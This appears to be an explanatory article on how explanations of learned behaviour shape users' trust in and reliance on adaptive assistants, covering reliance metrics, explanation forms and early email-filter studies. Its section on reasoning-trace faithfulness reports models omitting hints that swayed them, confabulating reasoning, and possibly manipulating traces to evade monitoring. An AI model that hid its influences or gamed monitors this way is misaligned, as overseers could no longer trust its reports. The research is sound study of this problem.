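# How explanations of learned behaviour affect users' trust in adaptive assistants

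## What are an adaptive assistant, an explanation and well-placed trust?

An adaptive assistant is software that does tasks for a user and changes its behaviour by learning from data, feedback or past use. Examples range from email programs that learn to sort messages to chatbots that store facts about their users. Because the assistant keeps changing, its user has to keep judging when to rely on it. Since about 2000, researchers in human–computer interaction have tested whether explanations help people make that judgement. In this field, an explanation is information given to a user about why or how a system produced an output or took an action.

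Suppose an assistant files incoming email and books meetings. Last month it put every message from one airline into a Travel folder. The user then moved four of the airline's advertisements to the bin and declined two meetings that the assistant had proposed for Friday afternoons. This month, without anyone changing a setting, the assistant sends the airline's advertisements straight to the bin and keeps Friday afternoons free. A learning algorithm used each correction as a training example and adjusted the assistant's rules to fit. The new rules may be just what the user wanted, or the one for advertisements may also bin a notice that a flight has been rescheduled. Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, point out that a learning system can therefore give different outputs for the same input at different times, which breaks a basic principle of usable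 design.

The email sorter assigns messages to folders. Taken alone, it is an isolated learner, a single learning algorithm that researchers can study on one task, outside any larger assistant. Booking a meeting involves embedded learning, in which the learner is one part of a larger system that also plans, searches, remembers or acts. CALO, a research office assistant of the 2000s, is an example. If the assistant books a meeting at a bad time, an explanation of the preference it learned covers only one possible cause. The cause may also be an out-of-date calendar or a fault in the search for free slots.

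For the sorter, an explanation might read, "Moved to the bin because you binned four messages from this sender." It can correct the user's mental model, the picture of how the system works that they use to predict what it will do next. A user who believes the assistant looks only at the sender will expect it to bin the flight notice too, and will check, but one who believes it recognises advertisements will not. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, name wrong or incomplete mental models as a source of both overuse and underuse of AI.

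### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose working definition of trust the field still uses, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something if the agent fails. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer or delegating a task.

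Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which here is trust. The attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour, such as reliance, if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the system and confidence in one's own skill affect the later stages, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". A user may trust the assistant with a booking and still make it by hand because typing the request would take longer. Conversely, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a client who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option.

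People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. They call this misuse. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as when operators in paper mills refused automatic controllers.

They ask designers to aim for trust that fits the system, and they describe this fit in several ways. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. A user's trust has poor resolution if they feel about the same towards an assistant that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 95 per cent. Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to particular parts of a system, for instance when a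 user trusts an assistant's filing more than its booking. It has temporal specificity when it changes with the system's capability from moment to moment. Temporal specificity is especially hard to achieve with an adaptive assistant, since the trust a user built up last month may be based on a rule that no longer exists.

Calibrated trust therefore has to match reliability both overall and case by case, and users need different information for each. Lee and See divide the grounds of trust into performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A track record, such as the share of last month's filings that the user left unchanged, is performance information. It is enough to set the overall level of trust, but it does not show which of today's filings are wrong. Explanations of learned behaviour mostly supply process information,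 which might reveal those errors.

Judging an assistant's output case by case helps only when its errors follow a pattern that a person can recognise. Schemmer and colleagues note that nobody can pick out errors that occur at random. The best policy is then to accept everything from a system that performs better than oneself and nothing from one that performs worse. An assistant that has learned a faulty rule makes patterned errors, which is probably the best reason to expect an explanation of the rule to help.

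### How researchers measure them

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people for ratings. Schemmer and colleagues had people rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI." Holliday and colleagues had people rate a single statement at intervals during a session of 60 to 90 minutes, because one rating at the end would not show any earlier rise or fall in trust.

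Some questionnaires ask about reliance instead, and readers can easily mistake the answers for behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a chatbot and a dashboard for industrial tasks, measured "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to use the system for later decisions. Stated reliance only partly matches actual reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendation, so the self-reports accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed it.

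Observing reliance directly is simple in principle. The researchers show the system's answer along with the task and record whether the person's decision matches it. If they know which answers are right, they can compute two rates:

acceptance rate of right answers = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers

acceptance rate of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

Over-reliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, so the acceptance rate of wrong answers measures it directly. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right, and its rate is one minus the acceptance rate of right answers. Discrimination is a user's ability to tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones. Its simplest index is the gap between the two acceptance rates:

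discrimination gap = acceptance rate of right answers − acceptance rate of wrong answers

The gap between how often someone accepts right answers and how often they accept wrong ones is zero if they accept 80 per cent of each, and 100 percentage points if they accept every right answer and no wrong one.

A decision that matches the system's answer does not prove that the answer had any influence, since the person may have thought the same already. Schemmer and colleagues therefore borrowed a procedure from research on human advice. Participants answer alone, then see the system's answer, then answer again. The researchers set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two rates from the others:

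relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

A person who always ended up with the better of the two answers would score 1 on both measures. The team tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw the words that had driven it highlighted. RAIR was 30 per cent without the highlighting and 39 per cent with it, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). RSR hardly differed, at 72 and 69 per cent. Trust ratings were also similar, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so the questionnaire alone would not have picked up the difference in RAIR.

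Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that in many real settings people don't make their own decision before seeing the machine's advice. For example, people whose assistant files their messages usually don't choose a folder for each one before seeing where the assistant put it. The paper adds that deciding first may anchor people to their own choice.

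### A worked example

Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message needs a reply today, and gets 70 right. Because each question has only two options, a user who rejects a wrong answer always makes the right decision. The invented figures below compare the same user with and without explanations for the answers.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
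| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 50 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 15 | 24 |
| Acceptance rate of right answers | 71% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate of wrong answers | 50% | 80% |
| Discrimination gap | 21 points | 10 points |
| Answers accepted in all | 65 | 87 |
| Correct decisions | 65 | 69 |

Correct decisions are the right answers accepted plus the wrong answers rejected, so they rise from 50 + 15 = 65 without explanations to 63 + 6 = 69 with them. But the user has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A researcher could still truthfully report that decisions improved and, if the user's trust rating rose along with acceptance, as it might, that explanations raised trust.

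The extra acceptances show how this can happen. Without explanations, the user rejected 35 answers, of which 20 were right and 15 wrong. With explanations, the user accepted 22 more answers, of which 13 were right and 9 wrong. Picking 22 of the 35 at random would have given almost the same mix on average. In this example, the explanations made the user more willing to accept answers but didn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Accepting more answers still led to more correct decisions, because most of the rejected answers were right.

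A formula from Schoeffer and colleagues puts numbers on the two effects. If a system is right with probability p, and a user who cannot tell right from wrong accepts a share A of its answers, the expected share of correct decisions is

(1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A

With p at 0.7, such a user would make 56 correct decisions when accepting 65 answers, and about 65 when accepting 87. The user in the table makes 9 more correct decisions than this without explanations, but only about 4 more with them. Accepting more answers added nearly 9 correct decisions by itself, and weaker discrimination removed nearly 5. In both conditions, the user did worse than someone who accepts all 100 answers unread and gets 70 right.

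The size of the loss depends on the index. The gap between the acceptance rates must be small when a person accepts almost everything, so some researchers prefer d′, a measure from signal detection theory that converts each rate to a z-score before subtracting. It falls from 0.57 to 0.44. Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, Q, that places the result between the worst and the best possible at the same level of acceptance, and Q falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. All of these indices fall, but a reader who saw only Q might think the change trivial.

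If the assistant learned a bad rule and its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, a user who went on accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table would make about 61 correct decisions in 100 without explanations and 55 with them. The earlier gain from explanations depended on the assistant being right most of the time, and an adaptive assistant's accuracy can change from one month to the next.

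A real experiment produced a milder version of this pattern. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Written explanations raised the acceptance rate of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent and the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent. The acceptance rate of wrong advice went from 60.0 to 62.3 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Discrimination did not get worse, as it does in the invented case. The researchers found no sign that it got better either, though a sample of this size could miss a small improvement. Even with the most successful version of the interface, participants were correct 66.9 per cent of the time,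 less than the 75 per cent they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

### Where the measures disagree

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, nearly all from 2023 to 2025, that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. In 20 of them, people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Nine asked people about trust. The review excluded studies without a behavioural measure of appropriate reliance, so it cannot be used to estimate how many researchers use only questionnaires.

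Researchers agree on procedure but not on terms. Raees and Papangelis find three ways of classifying the same behaviour. In what they call the traditional view, used in ten studies, researchers consider only the advice and the final decision. In the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, also used in ten, they count only cases in which the person and the system initially disagreed. Two studies adopt the dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 and which classifies behaviour by whether the technology's influence on people helped or harmed them.

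| First answer, advice, final decision | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

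A person who corrects a mistake after good advice has relied appropriately under the traditional view but over-relied, to their benefit, under the dominance view. The choice of view also changes the measured rate of over-reliance. In the earlier example, the user accepted 15 of the 30 wrong answers without explanations, so the rate under the traditional view is 50 per cent. If the user had already made the same mistake alone in 9 of those 15 cases, the appropriateness view excludes them. Bad advice then changed the user's mind in 6 of the remaining 21 cases, or 29 per cent. The higher figure measures how many errors get through, and the lower one measures how many the assistant caused.

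Some researchers define under-reliance and over-reliance over a whole set of decisions. For Schoeffer and colleagues, a person under-relies when they accept a smaller share of answers than the system gets right, and over-relies when they accept a larger one. The user without explanations accepted 65 answers from an assistant that got 70 right, so they count as slightly under-reliant, even though they accepted half of the wrong answers. The overall level of reliance can therefore look nearly perfect while the individual choices are poor. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) addresses this problem by defining reliance as the probability of following the system's recommendation and comparing people with an ideal rational decision-maker. It separates what people lose by following the system too often or too seldom from what they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

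Even within one view, two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations that listed the features behind the AI's output, meaning people switched to correct advice more readily. The same explanations gave a lower RSR than no explanation at all, meaning people gave up more of their own correct answers. Quoting only one of these figures could make the examples look like a success or a failure.

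All these measures fit a system that offers one answer at a time, which can be checked against a known correct answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used them on classification tasks and in single sessions, and that 20 of the 22 studies used lay participants. They add that few studies examine reliance on a system whose performance changes over time. Romeo and Conti distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. If the email assistant bins the flight notice and the user never opens the bin, the user has neither accepted nor rejected the assistant's decision, so an acceptance rate that counts only explicit choices will not include the error.

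## What forms can an explanation of learned behaviour take?

The notice "Moved to the bin because you binned four messages from this sender" is one way to explain what an email sorter has learned. A classifier small enough to work out by hand can illustrate several others. It adds up the weights of the words in a message that are in its vocabulary, then files the message under "work" if the total is above zero and under "sport" otherwise. Suppose Bob, a colleague, writes to ask whether a project deadline clashes with hockey practice. The word "deadline" has a weight of +3, "Bob" +1 and "hockey" −2. The total is +2, so the message goes to "work".

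### Explaining one decision

A feature attribution lists how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Here it consists of the three weights, which explain why the output was "work". They also explain why it was not "sport", because they show that "hockey" counted towards "sport" but the other two words outweighed it.

The user may also want to know how sure the classifier is. The logistic function turns any total into a number between 0 and 1:

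confidence in "work" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

A total of zero gives 0.5, and a total of +2 gives about 0.88. The 0.88 is the real chance of a right answer only if about 88 per cent of messages with that score belong under "work". The designer has to check this against messages that people have filed themselves.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Without "deadline", the total would be −1 and the message would go to "sport". Removing "Bob" instead would leave the total at +1, so the output would not change. A program can find a counterfactual by removing each word in turn and running the classifier again. An interface can also answer "What if?" questions by letting users choose a change and see the result.

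An example-based explanation shows a similar case, such as an earlier message that Bob sent about a deadline and the user filed under "work". The program might pick the stored message that shares the most words with the new one. Users may find the example easy to grasp, but this classifier files new messages using only the weights it learned from old ones.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, calls an explanation of a single prediction local and an explanation of the model's general logic global. Counterfactuals are local, but Haag classes example-based explanations as global, since they use similar cases to explain how the model behaves. For this classifier, the fullest global explanation is the whole table of weights, including those for words that Bob didn't use, such as "invoice" at +2 and "goalkeeper" at −4. A user with the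 table can work out where any future message will go.

The program can take these explanations directly from the weights because the classifier is what Haag calls intrinsically interpretable. A large neural network has no single weight for "deadline", so designers use post-hoc methods, which they apply to a model after training. One such method changes the input and measures how much the output changes. Deleting a word shows its exact contribution in the small classifier but can mislead in a large network. If the network treats "deadline" and "due date" as interchangeable and a message contains both, deleting either one alone may change nothing, so both will look unimportant.

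Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied what people ask about software that reacts to their situation, and sorted explanations by the question each one answers. Their types are "what" (the system did), "why", "why not", "how to" (get a given result), "what if", "inputs" (the information the system uses), "outputs" (the results it can produce) and "certainty". A counterfactual answers "how to", and a confidence figure answers the question about certainty. The list does not include "what changed?", although users of an adaptive assistant have particular reason to ask it.

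### Explaining what changed

Suppose the user moves Bob's message to "sport", and the classifier lowers the weight of "hockey" from −2 to −5 in response. The message's total falls to −1.

| Question | Form | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this folder? | Feature attribution | "deadline" +3, "Bob" +1, "hockey" −2 | "deadline" +3, "Bob" +1, "hockey" −5 |
| How sure? | Confidence | 88% for "work" | 73% for "sport" |
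| How to get the other folder? | Counterfactual | Remove "deadline" | Remove "hockey" |
| What if "Bob" were missing? | What-if test | "Work" (total +1) | "Sport" (total −2) |
| What changed? | Comparison of weights | | "hockey" went from −2 to −5 |

A standard learning step for such a classifier would instead lower the weight of every known word in the message by the same amount. Lowering each by 1 gives "deadline" +2, "Bob" 0 and "hockey" −3, which also add up to −1. Bob's message ends up in the same folder either way, but later messages may not. For example, a message whose only known word is "Bob" still goes to "work" if only "hockey" changed, but goes to "sport" if all three weights changed, because its total is then 0.

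*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza et al., 2015) describes an engineer who moves a hockey message from Bob to a sports folder and can only hope that the system learns from the topic and not the sender. A notice such as "Filed under 'sport' because you moved a similar message" would be true in either case, so it would not help the engineer predict where Bob's next message will go. To do that, the explanation has to include the old and new weights or list the other messages that would now change folders. EluciDebug, the paper's email prototype, uses arrows to show rises and falls in confidence and a grey background to mark messages whose predicted folder has just changed.

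Comparing weights is practical when a model has weights for only a few dozen words, but retraining a neural network can change millions of weights, none of which means anything to a user. The designer can still run the old and new versions on the same messages and list the messages they treat differently.

### Forms that larger assistants need

When learning is embedded in a larger assistant, users have questions that cannot be answered with a table of weights. For example, if the assistant is trying to book a meeting with Bob and nothing seems to be happening, the user may want to know what it is doing. The interface can show the current activity, such as "Waiting for Bob's calendar". To produce this display, the assistant logs each step of a task as the step starts and ends, and the interface turns the latest entry into a sentence. The log can also show whether a learned preference affected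 the booking.

Provenance is where the information behind an answer came from. The assistant links its answer to each calendar entry, message or web page it retrieved. If it proposes Thursday because an old copy of the calendar had that day free, the user can follow the link and see how old the copy is. The link shows which source the assistant retrieved, but the user still has to check that the answer follows from it.

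Many chatbots adapt to a user without any change to the model's weights. They keep notes as ordinary text, such as "Prefers no meetings on Friday afternoons". Before generating a reply, they select the notes that seem relevant and add them to the model's input. The interface can list all the stored notes, and a new note shows what changed. The list doesn't show which notes were added to the input for a particular reply, though a log can. Even then, an added note may not have affected the reply.

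A reasoning trace is the text that a language model generates before its final answer. The model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and each new token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it, so the trace can affect the answer. Developers train reasoning models to generate a long trace before answering.

Users of the best-known chatbots don't usually see the trace itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary. To compare the forms experimentally, they had GPT-4o-mini summarise traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and had DeepSeek-V3 write post-hoc explanations that argued for R1's answers. A summary can leave out or distort parts of the trace, even if the trace closely followed the computation. Because the post-hoc explanations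 were a different model's arguments, they didn't record how R1 reached its answers.

An explanation can draw on a language model's internal activations instead of the text it writes. As the model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect activations from many texts, label each text with a property of interest, such as the answer the model eventually gave, and train a small classifier called a probe to predict the label from the numbers. The simplest probes work like the email classifier, but with a weight for each number instead of each word. An interface can display a probe's output as a gauge beside the chat. If a probe is accurate, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it.

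### Soundness and completeness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows the terms "soundness" and "completeness" from logic to describe how well an explanation matches a system. Soundness is the extent to which each part of the explanation is true of the system, and completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system. Suppose a classifier weighs the words "deadline", "Bob" and "hockey" and files a message under "work". The explanation "Filed under 'work' partly because it contains 'deadline'" is sound but incomplete, since it leaves out the other two words. "Filed under 'work' because Bob is a colleague" is unsound, because the classifier has no information about colleagues and would have filed the message under "work" without Bob's name.

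Designers can vary soundness and completeness separately. Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender that chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as tempo. The soundest explanation showed some of the actual trees. A less sound one showed a single tree trained to imitate the vote, and the least sound showed a tree with only one test. The researchers varied completeness by showing 5, 10 or all 15 of the listeners whose tastes the system had matched to the user's, and by including or leaving out the system's certainty and an overview of how it worked.

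The imitation tree is a stand-in model, a common way to explain a complex system. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a stand-in can't be fully faithful. If it computed exactly what the original does in a form people could understand, the original wouldn't need explaining. This argument is convincing for a stand-in that covers the whole model, but it doesn't rule out true statements about part of a model, such as the effect of deleting one word from one message.

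Users can also misunderstand a true explanation. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, point out that people infer things that an explanation does not convey. A user who learns that Bob's message would have gone to "sport" without "deadline" might conclude that every message with "deadline" goes to "work". But a message with "deadline" and "goalkeeper" has a total of −1 and goes to "sport". Xuan and colleagues propose pairing explanations so that one covers what the other leaves open. Here the designer could add the goalkeeper message as a second example.

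More complete explanations take longer to read. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries with detailed accounts of the data behind a model. Participants who could open the details step by step took in more content than those who saw summaries, and reported a similar mental load. Showing all the details at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than showing a summary. For the email sorter, these results favour a one-line reason that users can expand to see the attribution, and then the weight table.

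Readability is a poor guide to faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the output. "Because Bob is a colleague" is easier to read than three numbers, but it is false. Users can discover this by deleting Bob's name and seeing that the message does not move. The risk of a readable but false explanation is greater with language models, which learn from text in which people justify their answers. A model can generate a convincing justification whether or not it matches the model's computation, and users have no list of weights to check it against.

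### How faithful are reasoning traces?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. A faithful trace can still contain bad reasoning, and a user who spots the mistake learns something about the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the alternative as a shortcut, in which the prompt affects the answer directly rather than through the trace, however plausible the trace is.

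Researchers can't look up the true reason for a model's answer, so they introduce one and check whether the model's reasoning trace mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and traces from DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

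Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, with no clear relation to size. Across all models, it was 79.4 per cent for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent for hints that cited a professor, and only 35.5 per cent for hints that the model itself had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. The last result is worrying for assistants with memory, because their input routinely includes notes about earlier conversations.

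These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young used another language model to judge the traces. A second procedure, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possible updates to the model. The tests all show that omissions are common, but they don't establish a general rate.

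Young also searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked the models to choose an option, not to list what influenced them. Either way, someone who saw only the answer would usually not have learned of the hint.

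Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to judging a trace unfaithful because it omits a hint. They argue that the trace may only be incomplete, since any short text has to leave out most of what a network computes. They worked mainly with three small models. When a hint had changed the answer, these models' traces omitted it at least 80 per cent of the time. They replaced these traces with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings the answer changed more than 20 per cent of the time, and in one setting 60 per cent, so those traces had contributed to it.

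They also generated many traces for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma-3-4B would acknowledge the hint was close to 90 per cent. A 13 per cent chance for each trace would be enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 89 per cent. The comparison between hints is stronger evidence. When the researchers put the hint in a metadata tag or marked the option with black squares, generating more traces made little difference, so lack of space can't explain those omissions. Zaman and Srivastava have shown that an omission alone does not make a trace false, but a user normally reads only one trace and can't see what it leaves out.

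A trace can also misrepresent when the model settled on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut traces off at various points and tried to predict the final answer by probing the model's activations, by making the model answer at once, and by having another language model read the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the reading model could predict the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the three methods rose more nearly together. Their index of mismatch, based on how differently the probe's and the reading model's accuracy rose, was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

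So a trace seems to be a poorer record of the process when the question is easy, as many everyday requests to an assistant probably are. But some of the text did reflect the process, since backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe registered a large shift.

Even if the trace does affect the answer, readers may not be able to tell which parts matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by having the model continue 50 times from just before it and 50 times from just after it:

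importance of a step = share of runs that reach the original answer with the step − share without it

In one geometry problem, a remark about checking the set-up for errors made no difference to the share of correct answers. A similar remark about the coordinates of one point raised that share from about 52 to 94 per cent, because it led the model to find a sign error. Such steps were rare, at about 2 per cent of all steps in the smallest model with its extended reasoning mode off. When Du and colleagues had language models pick out the important steps from the text, even the best model scored only about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Training helped, but mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. A skilled human reader might do better than these models. A logically necessary step can also score zero if the model would have reached the right answer from any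 point.

Users can instead ask the assistant afterwards what influenced its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that reasoning models don't acknowledge the influence of their own traces. Users also can't safely treat a repeated explanation as confirmed, because a model could give the same false explanation every time. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) distinguishes tests of whether a model's explanation stays the same from tests of whether it matches the internal process. The paper also cites Anthropic's 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, according to which the model may go further than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in manipulating its trace to evade monitoring during covert side tasks.

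Some researchers therefore compare traces directly with the model's computation. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic mapped the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases, not visible in the text, where the model had made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) translates internal states into words, layer by layer, and compares them with the visible trace. Faithful and unfaithful traces followed similar paths through the layers, with systematic differences that depended on how far the trace had progressed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that such comparisons use selected internal signals, which may capture only part of the computation. Comparison can therefore expose an unfaithful trace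 but cannot prove that a trace is faithful.

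## What did studies of single learning algorithms find?

Researchers who study a single learning algorithm can avoid unfaithful explanations if the classifier is small enough. They can show people the actual rules or weights it uses and study how they respond. Pazzani did this with email filters in *Representation of Electronic Mail Filtering Profiles* (2000) to find out what kind of learned filter people would be willing to use.

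### Rules, weights or typical words

Pazzani collected 193 messages sent to a university professor, 100 unwanted and 93 important. The unwanted ones included announcements of talks and calls for papers that looked much like important mail, so the task was harder than catching junk. The participants, 133 computing students, imagined that they were the professor's assistant. Each sorted 40 messages into "forward" and "discard" and found out after every message whether the choice was correct. Only 15 students made fewer than two mistakes in the first ten messages, but 81 did in the last ten, so most of them could do the task well by the time they judged the filters.

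Three algorithms learned filters from the professor's mail:

- The rule learner produced a list of conditions, such as discarding a message if its body contains both "free" and "call". The filter forwards any message that matches no rule.
- The linear model works like the hockey classifier, with weights such as +11 for "remove" and −14 for "ICS", the students' department. It discards a message if the total is above zero.
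- The prototype model has two lists of typical words, one for each decision. It discards a message that contains more words from the discard list than from the forward list.

Suppose a message contains "business", "internet", "http", "me" and "talk", and none of the filters' other words. The linear model adds 7 + 10 + 8 − 10 − 2 and subtracts a constant of 1. The total is 12, so it discards the message. The prototype model also discards it, because it finds three discard words and only two forward words. The rule filter forwards it, because no rule matches. If the message also contained "you", the rule for "business" and "you" would discard it.

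Each algorithm learned one filter from single words, another from word pairs such as "computer science", and a third from word pairs after Pazzani had reversed the labels of 20 per cent of the training messages. The filters trained on the reversed labels got 20 per cent of the original mail wrong. The students saw the text of all nine filters in random order and rated each from −3 to +3 for how willing they would be to let it make the decisions they had just been making.

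| Mean rating | Single words | Word pairs | Word pairs, 20% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.015 | −0.135 | −0.105 |
| Linear model | 0.421 | 0.518 | −0.120 |
| Prototype | 0.677 | 1.06 | 0.195 |

The prototype with word pairs was the best-rated filter, though its rating was lukewarm. It scored significantly higher than the linear model and the rules with word pairs, but its lead over the prototype with single words was only marginally significant.

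Pazzani first planned to study only rules, which are easy to follow, but came to think that the learned rules "do not seem credible". People can easily imagine counterexamples. A rule that discards messages containing "XXX" as pornography would also discard news of Super Bowl XXX. This may be why the prototype did better, since other words can outweigh a misleading one. But Pazzani measured only willingness to use a filter, so explaining the ratings by credibility is an interpretation.

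The mislabelled data tested whether people could recognise a bad filter by reading it. The bad prototype scored 0.87 lower than the good one, and the bad linear model scored 0.64 lower than its good version. Both differences were significant. The bad rules scored 0.03 higher than the good ones, even though the scale went down to −3 and left plenty of room for lower ratings. The good rules probably already looked so arbitrary that the bad ones looked no worse. One good rule, for example, discarded any message containing "by" and "Humanities". Pazzani suspects that the students noticed odd words in the bad linear model, since they were unlikely to notice small changes in its coefficients.

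So people failed to notice errors in the format that was easiest to follow. The students also rated the bad prototype above the good rules, so a filter's format could matter more to them than errors in a fifth of its decisions. The experiment doesn't show whether they could have picked out individual wrong decisions, because they were judging whole filters. Rules have proved more persuasive in some later work. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that rule-based and example-based explanations often made people rely more on AI predictions, even incorrect ones.

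### Which explanations people understood

In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), by Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, rule-based explanations ranked first rather than last. The study used 122 messages that an employee of the energy company Enron had filed in four folders: Personal, Resumé, Bankrupt and Enron News. Thirteen students without a computing background worked through printouts of the messages with pens, thinking aloud as they tried to improve a "virtual email assistant". They spent 15 minutes with each type of explanation.

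The rule explanation gave the rule used to file the message, for example that messages from Toni Graham go to Resumé. The keyword explanation listed up to five words that counted most in favour of the folder and up to five that counted most against it. The similarity explanation began with "Wow!" and showed the training message that had contributed most to the decision.

| Explanation | Accuracy of the classifier | Ranked easiest to understand | Ranked favourite | Predicted a new message's folder |
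|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 75% | 9 of 13 | 7 of 13 | Nearly all |
| Keywords | 60% | 3 of 13 | 3 of 13 | Nearly all |
| Similarity | 60% | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |

The results are compatible with Pazzani's, because people can find a rule clear and still not want to use it. Stumpf and colleagues also showed the rule that applied to the current message, with the others listed below it, whereas Pazzani's students judged a whole list of rules without reference to a particular message.

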